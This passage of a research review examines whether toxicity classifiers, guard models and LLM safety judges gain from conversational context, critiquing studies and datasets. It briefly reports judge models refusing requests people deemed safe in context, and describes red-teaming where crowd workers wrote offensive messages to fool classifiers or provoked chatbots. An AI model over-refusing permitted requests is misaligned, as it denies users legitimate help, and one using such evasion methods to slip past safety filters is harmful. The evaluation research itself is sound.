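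Those gains also don't show that the classifiers understood the replies. Neither had learned to distinguish the parent comment from the reply, so each scored the two as one text. Toxic comments tend to attract toxic replies, so a classifier could rank replies better just by detecting the parent's tone.

Menini and colleagues report a much larger difference, in the opposite direction. BERT's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for abusive and non-abusive tweets, was 0.893 when it saw only the tweet and 0.756 to 0.766 when it also saw the thread. The in-context dataset has fewer abusive tweets, which makes learning harder, so the team cut both datasets to 800 abusive and 6,456 non-abusive tweets. The gap remained, with scores of 0.903 without the thread and 0.766 to 0.783 with it.

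*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) cites this study as evidence that added context often has a negligible or negative effect on classifiers. The study's comparison can't show this effect because the labels changed along with the input. The first model predicted how people label a tweet they see alone, while the second predicted how they label it after reading the thread.

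Swearing makes the snippet labels much easier to predict. Based on the correlations between profanity and the abusive label in the two conditions, a classifier that flagged every tweet with a swear word would have an estimated F1 for abusive tweets of about 0.81 on the snippet labels and 0.45 on the in-context labels. BERT scored 0.83 and 0.57, so it improved on the swear-word rule far more on the in-context labels, where its own score was lower.

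A fair test needs a third model, trained and tested on in-context labels but shown only the tweet. Two later teams trained such a model. Bourgeade and colleagues, using the 4,949 tweets they could still retrieve, report a macro F1 of 0.77 without the thread and 0.75 to 0.77 with context joined to the tweet. Anuchitanukul and colleagues, who had corrected some of the labels, report an F1 for toxic tweets of 0.40 without the thread and 0.38 to 0.41 with it. The large drop that Menini and colleagues found therefore comes almost entirely from the change in labels.

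Yu and colleagues found a small gain on their Reddit pairs when RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, was also given the parent comment. Weighted F1, which averages the scores for hate, counter-hate and neutral comments by how common each label is, rose from 0.58 to 0.61. With extra training data, it rose from 0.61 to 0.64. The extra data were Reddit pairs on which the annotators had agreed less, plus another dataset about whether one comment agrees with or attacks another.

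Adding the parent comment raised the score by 0.02 or 0.03 in all four versions of the model, which is encouraging. But the test set had only about 710 pairs, and the paper does not mark the gain from adding the parent alone, from 0.58 to 0.61, as significant. It marks the score of 0.64 as significant, but relative to the 0.58 model, which had neither the parent nor the extra data. The gain from the parent is also small for a dataset in which the parent changed 38% of the human labels.

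The score for counter-hate improved most in the plain comparison, from 0.38 to 0.44, which makes sense because counter-hate is by definition a response. Yu and colleagues also examined the errors that were corrected by adding the parent comment. In 48% of them, the target comment alone lacked the necessary information, and 19% involved sarcasm or irony. They don't count the new errors that adding the parent introduced.

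### Joining the context or encoding it separately

The usual way to give a classifier context is to join it to the comment as one input, often with a marker between the two. Bourgeade and colleagues suspect that the extra words act as "distractors", since the context is often longer than the comment. They tried two designs in which one part of the model processes the context separately and passes a representation of it to the part that processes the comment. Anuchitanukul and colleagues had earlier tried three similar designs.

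The table gives the best score for each approach. The first four rows are F1 for the toxic class, from Anuchitanukul and colleagues, and the last five are macro F1, from Bourgeade and colleagues.

| Data | Target alone | Context joined | Context encoded separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter, corrected labels | 0.403 | 0.390 | 0.413 |
| Reddit hate speech | 0.803 | 0.799 | 0.811 |
| Gab hate speech | 0.906 | 0.907 | 0.911 |
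| Contextual Abuse Dataset | 0.511 | 0.509 | 0.525 |
| Contextual Abuse Dataset | 0.711 | 0.700 | 0.730 |
| Reddit pairs, hate or not | 0.691 | 0.674 | 0.695 |
| Twitter, retrievable tweets | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.708 |
| French tweets, hate speech | 0.548 | 0.557 | 0.779 |
| French tweets, stereotypes | 0.634 | 0.656 | 0.700 |

Joining the context to the comment rarely helped. Encoding it separately raised the score in eight of nine rows, but usually by 0.02 or less. The separate-encoding column also has an advantage because it shows the best of several designs, and one of them is likely to beat the baseline by luck. No single design was best in every row. On the Reddit pairs, for example, one of the two designs by Bourgeade and colleagues scored 0.695 and the other 0.596. They state that both designs consistently beat joining, except on the Twitter data, but their results don't match this.

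The large gain on French hate speech mostly reflects a no-context baseline that had barely learned the task, with an F1 of 0.13 on the hateful tweets. The English gains are confounded because the models with and without context started from different language models. A better control would be the same design with a dummy text in place of the context. Bourgeade and colleagues built one for their error analysis, but their results table omits its score.

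Anuchitanukul and colleagues overstate their gains on Twitter. Their text gives an improvement of 0.14 on the full test set and 0.17 on tweets whose labels had changed, while their table of results shows 0.010 and 0.026. They mark many of the gains as significant, but their test compares the distributions of the models' predicted probabilities, so it can show that two models behave differently but not that one is more accurate.

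The largest improvement was on 356 abusive comments from the Contextual Abuse Dataset for which annotators had needed context, where F1 rose from 0.562 to 0.681. Since every comment in this subset is abusive, false positives are impossible and F1 depends only on recall, which rose from 39% to 52%. A model that just flagged more comments would improve in the same way. On the full test set, which includes harmless comments, the same design raised F1 by only 0.014.

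### Why the gains are small

The "distractors" explanation has only a little support. Anuchitanukul and colleagues found that F1 on Reddit hate speech fell from 0.803 to 0.669 when they joined the target and context into one text, but only to 0.799 when they entered them as two marked segments. Most of the drop therefore came from losing the boundary between the comments or from cutting off text that exceeded the model's limit. Menini and colleagues found no significant difference between showing one earlier tweet and showing all of them, and Bourgeade and colleagues found no correlation between the length of the context and their models' predictions.

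A second explanation, which Pavlopoulos and colleagues favor, is that few comments depend on context. This fits their data. Showing context changed only about 5% of the labels on randomly sampled Wikipedia comments, so even a classifier that used context perfectly would gain little over one that saw only the comment.

The rarity of context-sensitive comments in test data can't be the whole explanation, though. Anuchitanukul and colleagues built a Twitter test set in which context had changed the labels of 395 of the 956 tweets, and adding the thread still raised the score by only 0.01. On those 395 tweets, F1 was between 0.19 and 0.22 with or without the thread, lower than the 0.28 that labeling them all toxic would have scored.

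A more likely explanation is rarity in the training data, where only about 5% of the tweets had changed labels. To test this, the team generated artificial examples whose labels were meant to depend on context, such as harmless tweets full of swearing. A model trained only on these scored 0.45 on the changed tweets, but its score on the full test set fell from 0.41 to 0.24. It may have learned only that swearing is harmless, as it is in many of the changed tweets. Adding artificial toxic context to the real data worked better, raising both scores slightly above those from real data alone, to 0.26 on the changed tweets and 0.43 on the full set.

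Bourgeade and colleagues also use rarity to explain why context helped more in French. They say that annotators needed context for 68% of the French tweets but only about 30% of the Contextual Abuse Dataset. However, the 68% is 431 of the 634 tweets that contained a stereotype, or 8% of all the French tweets. The 30% is probably also a share of the abusive comments alone, because in the version of the dataset that Anuchitanukul and colleagues used, annotators needed context for 1,410 abusive comments, which is about a third of the abusive comments and 6% of the total. Abuse does seem to depend on context more often in the French data, but context-dependent abuse is a small part of both datasets.

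### The wrong piece of context

The parent comment may often be the wrong context to show. Markov and Daelemans took 3,346 hateful comments on Dutch news posts and trained a model to tell whether the hate was aimed at migrants or at someone else. Annotators had marked which earlier text, if any, they needed to identify the target. Of the comments that needed context, 88% depended on the original post, 7% on the preceding comment and 5% on a comment further up. For instance, "I would have served pork steaks" makes sense only to someone who knows that it appeared under an article about a Muslim woman who was served alcohol.

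The model's macro F1 was 0.63 with the comment alone, 0.63 with the preceding comment added, 0.65 with the post added and 0.69 with the text the annotators had marked. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* attributes the gain from 0.63 to 0.69 to previous replies, but adding only the preceding comment did not raise the score.

The score of 0.69 is probably inflated. Annotators marked context only for comments that needed it, so the mere presence of added text was a clue. In the test set, 58% of the comments aimed at migrants needed context, compared with 38% of the others. The changes in accuracy are what one would expect from a model that had learned to guess "migrants" whenever context was attached:

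| Hate aimed at | Context needed | Correct with comment alone | Correct with marked context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Migrants | Yes | 67% | 81% |
| Migrants | No | 71% | 65% |
| Someone else | Yes | 48% | 42% |
| Someone else | No | 72% | 84% |

The model improved in the two groups where that guess is right and got worse in the two where it is wrong. Markov and Daelemans also trained a model on the marked context without the comment and got an F1 of 0.60, which they take as evidence that the context is informative. But a rule that ignores the text and always guesses "migrants" when there is context, and "someone else" when there isn't, would score about 0.59.

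The gain of 0.02 from the post doesn't have this problem, since every comment has a post. Other studies also suggest that the topic of the discussion is useful context. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* lists a gain of 5 points in F1 from adding usernames and article titles in the Fox News data, and gains of 2 to 6 points from adding article titles and earlier comments in a 2023 study by Pérez and colleagues. The Fox News result is hard to interpret because usernames could let a classifier recognize people who repeatedly post hateful comments.

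### Predicting which posts need context

If context-sensitive comments are too rare to learn from, developers could look for more of them. Xenos and colleagues trained a BERT model to predict how much a post's toxicity score would change if raters saw the parent post. Given one post that was context-sensitive and one that wasn't, the model predicted a larger change for the context-sensitive one about 80% of the time. They then used it to pick 250 posts from an archive of two million, and 39.6% of the posts it picked were context-sensitive, compared with 17.2% of 250 random posts.

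The model's input was only the post, and adding the parent comment didn't help. Xenos and colleagues suggest that the text of a reply such as "NO!!" is enough to show that it needs context. They propose using predictions of which comments need context to build richer training sets and to tell moderators when to read the parent, which would save time on the many comments that are clear without it.

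The 17.2% figure suggests that the definition of context-sensitive is too loose. A post counted as context-sensitive if the two groups' toxicity scores differed by more than the sum of their standard errors, which will often happen by chance with only a few raters per post. The approach could still work with a stricter definition, but it would find fewer posts.

Xenos and colleagues also report that adding the parent comment clearly reduced Perspective's error only on posts whose scores differed by at least 0.2 between the two groups of raters. This fits the idea that context helps where it is needed, but the raters who saw the parent mostly gave lower scores, so anything that lowered Perspective's scores would also reduce its error on those posts. Joining a polite parent to a rude reply could lower them without the model understanding either comment.

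### Newer models

BERT and its relatives are very small by current standards, so perhaps they couldn't follow a conversation. As of late 2026, small fine-tuned models still gain little from seeing the parent comment. Dencker and colleagues fine-tuned four small multilingual models on 7,388 pairs of comments, labeled for hate, constructive speech and agreement with the parent. When the models saw the parent, average F1 across the three tasks rose by 0.003 or 0.004 for three of them and fell by 0.020 for the fourth. The best model went from 0.816 to 0.820.

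The mmBERT model's F1 on hateful comments fell from 0.55 to 0.37 when its input included the parent comment, although its overall average rose slightly.

Seeing the parent comment made little difference when models classified whether a reply agreed with it, although agreement depends on both comments and the parent should help a lot. F1 rose by only 0.01 to 0.02 for three models and fell by 0.02 for the fourth. The best model scored 0.71 without seeing the parent. A reply's wording can reveal a good deal about agreement, but these results suggest that small models make poor use of the parent even when the task depends on it.

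Large language models should be better at using context, but the evidence that it improves their labels is mixed. Yue and Vance compared Claude Haiku with raters who had seen the parent of each news comment. With each level of reply depth, toxicity fell by 0.13 percentage points according to the raters but rose by 1.92 points according to Haiku, which saw the same parents. Showing the parent barely changed how much Claude Sonnet, a larger model, over-flagged deeper replies, but it made the open model Qwen over-flag them, which it had hardly done without the parent.

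Part of the problem is that the models treat "you" as a sign of hostility. When Haiku saw comments alone, rewriting "you" in the third person removed about two thirds of its false rise with depth. When it also saw the parent comment, rewriting both comments removed only a quarter of the false rise among replies where at least one of the two addressed someone. The model also seems to treat something else in the exchange as toxic, perhaps the disagreement itself.

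These results concern where in a thread the errors fall, so context could still improve overall accuracy. They suggest that a developer should check the flag rate before considering context. Haiku flags 22% of news comments when it sees them alone, while the raters who saw the parent called 1.2% of replies toxic. If Haiku flags replies at about the same rate, roughly 95% of its flags would be false alarms by those raters' standard, even if it caught every toxic reply.

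Classifiers have gained more from a short description of the topic than from the parent comment. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) tested several models on 4,500 YouTube and TikTok comments in Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian. Adding two sentences about the video raised recall by 0.12 on average and F1 by up to 0.10. The best F1 was 0.819, from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old. The descriptions were written by hand and sometimes missed what the commenters were discussing, which the thread might have revealed.

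## Whether classifiers trained on single messages transfer to dialogue

The classifiers of forum comments and tweets in the last section were mostly trained and tested on the same kind of item. Chatbot developers often can't do this, because their classifier has to work in a conversation but most of the labeled data they can get consists of single messages. Classifiers trained on single messages usually do worse on dialogue. It is hard to find out why, because a dialogue test set also tends to come from a different source and use a different definition of harm.

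Despite their names, most "multi-turn" or "dialogue" datasets have labels for single messages, with the earlier turns included only as context. Of the datasets below, only the newest has labels for whole conversations.

### Why "I agree" gets past a message-level detector

Suppose one user tells a chatbot that the library should open on Sundays, and another says that everyone from the next town is a thief. The bot replies "I agree" to both. The second reply endorses an insult to a whole town, but a classifier that sees only the replies must label both the same way. Because people mostly agree about harmless things, it makes the fewest errors by passing "I agree" every time. The errors that remain are the error floor described earlier, and more training on single messages won't lower it.

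Adding the user's message to the input makes the right answer possible but doesn't guarantee it. A classifier that scores the user's message and the bot's reply as one text will flag the user's insult whatever the bot replies, even "That's unfair."

### Fooling a single-message classifier

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, trained BERT on Wikipedia comments and asked crowd workers to write offensive messages that the classifier would label safe. A message counted as offensive if it would be unacceptable in a friendly chat between people who had just met online. After every 1,000 successful messages, the team retrained the classifier on them and started a new round. Workers could earn up to five points per game, with two tries for each point. Their average score fell from 4.6 in the first round to 2.6 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

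In a fourth round, workers had to continue a friendly conversation between two strangers. The classifier still saw only their reply, and the average score went back up to 2.9. In one conversation, a person who is asked about cooking says they prefer reading, and the worker replies, "reading the menu doesnt count". This small insult is close to meaningless without the rest of the conversation.

The paper also reports that 77% of fourth-round messages got past the classifiers, compared with 18% in the third round. With two tries per point, a 77% pass rate would give an average score of about 4.7 points, but the reported average is 2.9. (The same calculation matches the reported scores for the first three rounds.) One of the fourth-round figures is probably wrong, but both show that the classifier became easier to fool once workers could use a conversation.

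The three single-message rounds together produced a dataset of 3,000 offensive and 27,000 harmless messages, and the fourth round produced another of the same size and composition. The single-message classifier has no meaningful score on the fourth-round data, because workers kept only the replies that it missed. After training that included the fourth-round data, BERT reached an F1 of 0.59 with only the reply as input and 0.66 with the conversation included.

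That gain from context may not be reliable. Anuchitanukul and colleagues trained classifiers on the fourth-round data alone and got an F1 of 0.66 using only the reply. Their best context design also scored 0.66, and their version of Dinan and colleagues' design scored 0.62.

A classifier does surprisingly well on the reply alone, given that workers were relying on the conversation to make their point. How the team built the dataset may explain some of this. All the offensive replies came from workers trying to fool a classifier, and all the harmless ones came from an older collection of small talk, so a classifier can score well partly by learning to tell the two sources apart.

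### Conversations with a provoked chatbot

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers chat with a bot for 14 turns while trying to provoke it into saying something unsafe. The workers marked each of the bot's replies as safe or unsafe and estimated how much of the population would object to it. Three other workers then checked the labels. The dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), has 78,874 messages in 5,784 conversations. About 39% of the messages are offensive, and people wrote two thirds of those. At least 84% of the conversations contain an offensive message.

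The team trained three classifiers of the same size, which differ in whether their training data included BAD and whether their input included the earlier turns. The table gives their F1 for offensive messages. The two middle columns use single messages that Dinan and colleagues had collected, one set written to fool a classifier and the other written without that goal.

| Training data | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary offensive messages | Messages written to fool a classifier | BAD |
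| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single messages | 0.848 | 0.951 | 0.859 | 0.607 |
| Single messages and BAD, last message only | 0.833 | 0.935 | 0.819 | 0.783 |
| Single messages and BAD, with earlier turns | 0.833 | 0.936 | 0.839 | 0.808 |

The classifier trained on single messages scores only 0.607 on BAD, not far above the 0.533 it would get by flagging every message. Missing context explains little of the poor score. Training on BAD raised it by 0.176 even though the classifier still saw only one message at a time, and adding the earlier turns raised it by another 0.025. Anuchitanukul and colleagues found a similarly small gain from context on BAD, from 0.748 to 0.765.

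Xu and colleagues conclude that the adversarial nature of the BAD training data matters most, but their comparison doesn't fully isolate its effect. The BAD data also included examples from the same bots and the same task as the test set, so ordinary conversations with those bots might have helped too.

The same table gives some evidence on transfer from dialogue to single messages. Adding dialogue to the training data, with the earlier turns included, lowered scores on single messages by only 0.015 to 0.020. However, these classifiers had also trained on single messages, so the result does not show that dialogue data can replace single-message data.

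The older in-context classifier from Dinan and colleagues performed less consistently. On single messages written to fool a classifier, it scored 0.514, while its single-message counterpart scored 0.676. It did slightly better than its counterpart on Wikipedia comments and ordinary offensive messages. On BAD it scored 0.483, lower than flagging every message would score. It had learned to use earlier turns in small talk between strangers, which apparently helped little when people were goading a bot.

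A weak single-message classifier can still be a decent filter. Xu and colleagues had people judge bot replies in 180 adversarial conversations. Without a filter, 55% of the replies were acceptable, compared with 87% with a single-message classifier and 94% with the classifier trained on BAD. Both filters checked the user's message as well as the bot's, and the bot changed the subject if either was flagged, so catching a user's insult kept the bot from agreeing with it.

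### Replies that are unsafe only in context

Many BAD messages are offensive on their own. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) tried to exclude such messages from DiaSafety, the dataset they present in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*. It has 11,492 pairs of a user message and a reply, and 5,181 of the replies are unsafe. Workers first judged each reply alone, and the team removed those they found unsafe. Workers then judged other replies with the user's message also shown. In one pair, the user mentions flying over Cape Verde and the bot says, "I bet the people there are pretty lazy."

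The instructions differed by type of harm. For replies that might offend the user, workers imagined being that user and said whether they would be offended. For replies to people in distress, they judged whether the reply could harm the person's mental or physical health. The other three types were biased opinions, unqualified medical advice and agreement with something toxic.

Automatic classifiers supplied the safety labels for medical advice and toxic agreement, which make up about half the dataset. These labels matched human judgments in about 92% of a sample of 200. People labeled the other types, and their agreement (kappa) was lowest, at 0.24, for replies that ignore a risk to the user and highest, at 0.50, for replies that offend the user.

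The team then tested existing detectors. Detoxify is an open toxicity classifier trained on online comments, and Perspective is the Google service described earlier.

| Classifier | Input | Unsafe replies caught | Safe replies wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detoxify | Reply | 5% | 2% |
| Detoxify | User message and reply | 59% | 40% |
| Perspective | Reply | 6% | 3% |
| Perspective | User message and reply | 62% | 45% |
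| In-context classifier from Dinan and colleagues | User message and reply | 56% | 37% |
| BAD classifier | User message and reply | 58% | 26% |
| Detoxify, further trained on DiaSafety | User message and reply | 82% | 22% |
| RoBERTa, trained on DiaSafety | User message and reply | 86% | 14% |

Detoxify's 5% is partly an effect of filtering, because the team had used Detoxify to remove replies that looked toxic before anyone labeled them. The team didn't use Perspective for this, but it detects much the same thing, so its 6% isn't independent of the filtering either. Both numbers reflect how the team chose the replies more than how often a message-level detector would fail in ordinary conversations.

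Giving these two detectors the user's message raised their recall about tenfold, but also made them flag 40% to 45% of the safe replies. They were mostly reacting to toxic user messages, as in the "That's unfair" example. Their accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe replies, was about 59%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The BAD classifier is more informative because it was trained on messages in context, but it caught only 58% of the unsafe replies in DiaSafety. Its F1 for unsafe messages was 0.81 on BAD and 0.62 on DiaSafety. In both cases it judged one message given the earlier conversation, so the drop must come from other differences between the datasets. One is the definition of harm. Giving medical advice without a qualification isn't offensive, so training on BAD wouldn't have taught the classifier to flag it.

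Starting from a single-message detector may even hurt performance. After further training on DiaSafety, Detoxify had a macro F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.86 for a classifier that started from plain RoBERTa. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to Detoxify's earlier training on single messages. Their RoBERTa system also combined five models, one for each type of harm, which probably accounts for some of its lead. On the harder task of naming the type of harm, the five models scored 0.84 and a single model scored 0.81.

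### A reply-only classifier that seems to work

The DiaSafety results also give a reason for caution about test scores. Sun and colleagues trained another version of their classifier on the replies alone. If every unsafe reply looks safe out of context, this version should have had little useful information. Yet it reached an F1 of 0.71 at naming the type of harm, compared with 0.84 when it also had the user's message.

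It did especially well on toxic agreement, where it caught 86% of the unsafe replies with a precision of 77%. This is probably because the team drew prompts for this category from collections of toxic comments. When nearly every user message is toxic, nearly every "I agree" is unsafe, and a classifier can learn to flag agreement regardless of what the reply agrees with. In ordinary conversation, the same classifier would also flag harmless agreement, such as agreement about library hours.

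A reply-only classifier may score high because the context in the dataset is predictable from the reply, so a high score doesn't prove that context is unnecessary. To rule this out, a test set would need the same replies after both harmful and harmless messages.

### A change of domain without a change of unit

*ToxicChat* (2023), a dataset of prompts that people typed into a chatbot, is often mentioned alongside these results because detectors trained on social media did badly on it. A change of unit can explain almost none of that failure, since a social media comment and a user's prompt are both single messages, though a prompt may be longer. The kind of harm is different. A user can ask a chatbot for something harmful politely, without the insulting words that people usually use when they insult someone online.

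Detectors failed that badly on *ToxicChat*'s single messages, which came from a new source, so a similar failure on dialogue is weak evidence that dialogue was the problem. The BAD experiment supports this, since familiar training data accounted for about seven eighths of the improvement and earlier turns for the rest. DiaSafety is the exception, with a much larger gain from context, but its replies were chosen because they need context.

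For a developer with a fixed budget, this suggests first collecting single messages from the chatbot's own conversations, labeled by people who can see the earlier turns, and then adding those turns to the classifier's input. The exception would be a product whose users often say harmful things and where the main worry is that the bot will go along with them.

### Guard models in 2025 and 2026

Guard models, which check what users ask and what AI systems answer, have largely replaced comment classifiers for labeling harmfulness. They are bigger, and many can take a conversation as input. There is less evidence than one would expect on whether guard models trained on single messages transfer to dialogue, or the reverse.

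In *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter guard model, on the parts of DiaSafety that concern emotional and mental health. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.59, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. HateBERT, an older classifier of abusive comments, scored 0.51.

The two models rank in the opposite order on F1 in the same test, with HateBERT at 0.63 and Llama Guard at 0.36. A classifier that flagged every reply would get almost exactly HateBERT's score, so the score isn't evidence of skill. Park and colleagues' proposed method, which tracks how likely the chatbot is to use emotionally negative words, got an F1 of 0.64 and an area under the curve of 0.67. It was tuned on DiaSafety's training data, an advantage Llama Guard did not have.

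Llama Guard's low score may not be caused by dialogue. It checks for violations of a content policy, and a cheerful reply to someone in distress may not violate one. It also let through 291 of 299 prompts in MinorBench, a set of requests that are harmful when they come from children. Those are single requests, so there was no earlier conversation for it to miss. In both tests, the guard model and the test set seem to use different definitions of harm.

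In *Calling the Bluff*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 60,000 items in Chinese, English and Spanish, each labeled as a whole. The paper calls all the items dialogues, but they include material from collections of single tweets and comments as well as Reddit threads of at least four comments. The classifiers were trained and tested on this mixture, so their scores can't show transfer from single messages to dialogue or from dialogue to single messages.

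The paper's headline F1 of 0.93 measures whether the classifier picks the right category out of five, such as gambling or violence, not whether it detects harm. Harmless items have a category too, so a classifier could do well by recognizing the topic. One of the paper's models had an F1 of 0.88 for judging whether an item is harmful, while flagging everything would have scored 0.75.

A small experiment in the paper's appendix is more useful. The team wrote 60 pairs of dialogues, each pair ending with the same line. The earlier turns show the speaker reporting or opposing something harmful in one dialogue, and supporting it or recruiting for it in the other. The team ran seven versions of its classifiers on the full dialogues, and none got both dialogues right in more than two pairs. Tossing a coin for each dialogue would get about 15 pairs right.

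The classifiers usually gave both dialogues in a pair the same verdict. When the verdicts differed, they mostly flagged the harmless dialogue and passed the harmful one. The reported error rates imply that each version did this in 5 to 12 pairs. This may be because a person who reports or opposes a crime has to name it, which puts more alarming words into the harmless dialogue.

Only the team labeled these pairs, and several pairs share the same final lines, so the exact counts don't mean much. The classifiers were also small, with about 100 million parameters, and larger models may well do better. But these classifiers had trained on labels for whole items and received the entire dialogue as input, and they still didn't use the earlier turns correctly.

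The paper gives one example with a larger model, Qwen3.5. Someone in a dialogue suggests passing an infection on to a person they dislike, and later turns offer sensible safety advice. The model labeled the dialogue harmless, but it identified the suggestion when required to assess the topic, evidence and severity before giving a verdict. One dialogue proves little, but the mistake is specific to judging a whole conversation, because a classifier that checked each message in turn would have judged the suggestion before the later advice could affect its verdict.

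### The missing experiments

Training and test labels come in the same three common kinds, which gives nine combinations. The table shows what evidence the experiments above provide on each.

| Trained on labels for | Tested on single messages | Tested on messages in context | Tested on whole conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single messages | F1 of 0.85 to 0.95 | F1 of 0.61 on BAD | No controlled test |
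| Messages in context | Little loss, but training also included single messages | F1 of 0.81 on BAD, 0.62 when moved to DiaSafety | No controlled test |
| Whole conversations | No controlled test | No controlled test | F1 of 0.88 in *Calling the Bluff*, with single messages mixed in |

Four of the nine cells, all involving whole-conversation labels, appear to be empty. Developers run guard models on entire conversations, but no published experiment seems to change the unit of judgment while keeping the source of the text and the definition of harm the same. The closest test of transfer from context-labeled messages to single messages is also incomplete, because nobody seems to have trained a classifier only on context-labeled messages.

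Filling the empty cells would require labeling the same conversations in two ways. One group of annotators would label every message in context, and another would give each conversation a single label. Researchers could then train a classifier on each set of labels and test both classifiers on both kinds of label. They would also have to decide what counts as equal training, because a 14-turn conversation yields 14 message labels but only one conversation label.

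BAD is a poor choice for this experiment, even though the any-part rule would turn its message labels into conversation labels without new annotation. At least 84% of its conversations would count as harmful, so a classifier could score well by flagging all of them. Any-part labels could also miss harm that builds up gradually, and catching that harm is the main reason to label whole conversations.

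## AI safety benchmarks scored by reply, exchange or conversation

Researchers also use harm labels to score AI systems. In a safety benchmark, a system answers a fixed set of prompts or takes part in prepared conversations, and a judge labels the system's replies. The judge is often another language model, because human experts are slow and expensive. It can label a single reply, an exchange (the user's message and the reply to it) or a whole conversation, and it may be given detailed information about the user's situation or none.

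### The same request in two situations

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 450 harmful-looking requests from an older benchmark, SORRY-Bench, with two contexts, one meant to make the request safe to answer and one meant to make it unsafe. For instance, a question about opening a lock without a key might come from a student on a locksmithing course or from someone who has just mentioned that the neighbors are away. The contexts follow Contextual Integrity, a theory of privacy based on who shares what information with whom, and on what terms.

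About 21 crowd workers judged each of the 900 combinations of request and context, compared with three to five per item in most of the comment datasets. *CASE-Bench* reports that context had a substantial effect on people's judgments (p < 0.0001), but the p-value is weak evidence about the size of the effect. Each kind of context received about 9,450 votes, so if the votes were independent, a gap of three percentage points would be enough to produce a p-value that low. The share of requests on which the majority changed its verdict between the two contexts would be more useful. Anyone with access to the data release, BriansIDP's *CASE-Bench* repository, can calculate this share because it includes every vote. Requests about child-related crimes can't contribute to the shift because they count as unsafe in every context.

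How impressive the model judges' scores are also depends on how often context changes people's verdicts. On the Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matches the human majority on 89% of items, the best result among seven models. Llama 3 70B matches it on 86%, and GPT-4o, the worst, on 78%. A judge that ignored context would give both versions of a request the same verdict. If people changed their verdict on every request, that judge would be right exactly half the time, and 89% would be impressive. But if they changed it on only a fifth of the requests, it could score up to 90%, higher than all seven models.

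Sun, Zhan and colleagues found that the models disagreed with human judgments mainly in the safe contexts, and that this was most noticeable in commercial models. These models apparently kept treating a request as harmful even when people accepted that there was a good reason for it. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better.

### The same advice for different users

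A verdict can also depend on who will act on the reply. Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safe for Whom?* with health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their main example, a user asks how to get in shape for a big event, and the reply suggests a moderate calorie deficit with no less than 1,200 calories a day. This advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has recently finished treatment for anorexia.

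The questions in the experiment, which the team based on Reddit posts, revealed nothing about the user. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability, taking into account factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 model then rated each reply from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for each user with a profile. The table gives the range of average ratings across the three models:

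| What the judge knew | Health advice | Financial advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about the user | 5.0 to 5.1 | 4.6 to 5.0 |
| Low-vulnerability profile | 5.1 to 5.4 | 5.4 to 5.8 |
| Medium-vulnerability profile | 4.0 to 4.5 | 4.4 to 4.9 |
| High-vulnerability profile | 2.8 to 3.0 | 2.9 to 3.2 |

Without user profiles, the judge rated advice to highly vulnerable users about two points safer than with them, and advice to users with low vulnerability slightly less safe. With equal numbers of the three kinds of user, ignoring the profiles would overstate safety by about 0.9 points for health and 0.4 for finance. The three models differed by no more than half a point in any row of the table, so the judge's knowledge of the user affected the scores far more than the choice of model did.

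The main weakness is that o3 was the only judge, and the team did not check its ratings against those of human experts. Kempermann and colleagues take the similar pattern across three models and two subjects as preliminary evidence that the judge is reliable. But o3 rated all six combinations, so a bias in its ratings would produce the same consistency. For example, o3 might lower its rating whenever a profile is alarming, whether or not the advice is bad for that person. Pairing the replies with profiles whose problems are unrelated to the question would test this.

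It is also unclear what the lower ratings measure. The judge knew about the anorexia but the model that gave the advice did not, so a model could lose two points here without having missed anything in the question. To estimate how much harm the advice would do, the judge should know as much as possible about the user, but to decide whether the model made a mistake, the judge should know only what the model knew.

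The team's second experiment gave the models some of this information by adding one, three or five facts about the user to each question. For highly vulnerable users, ratings rose from about 3 to almost 4, still a point below the rating for a generic user. Ratings hardly differed between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and the ones that people said they were most likely to mention. The two lists shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts for health and 3.75 for finance. What people say they would mention may differ from what they type.

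### How readily model judges change their verdicts

Adding context to a judge's prompt helps only if the judge uses it. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model judges, including three trained specifically for safety evaluation. They varied the facts about the request and the definition of harm in the prompt.

The test of added facts used 194 English prompts with slang or events from after July 2024, close to the end of the models' training data. Human annotators wrote a short explanation of each unfamiliar term. Adding these explanations raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06 and let some smaller models catch up with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations of local terms and events gave no consistent benefit, probably because the models already knew most of the terms.

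On the multilingual prompts, the judges kept their original verdict more than 70% of the time, which Alloula and colleagues call surprising. This isn't necessarily a failure, because the explanations never changed the correct label, so a judge that had already understood the prompt had no reason to change its verdict. Some of the changed verdicts were probably noise, because the judges that changed the most after a relevant explanation also tended to change the most after one taken from another prompt.

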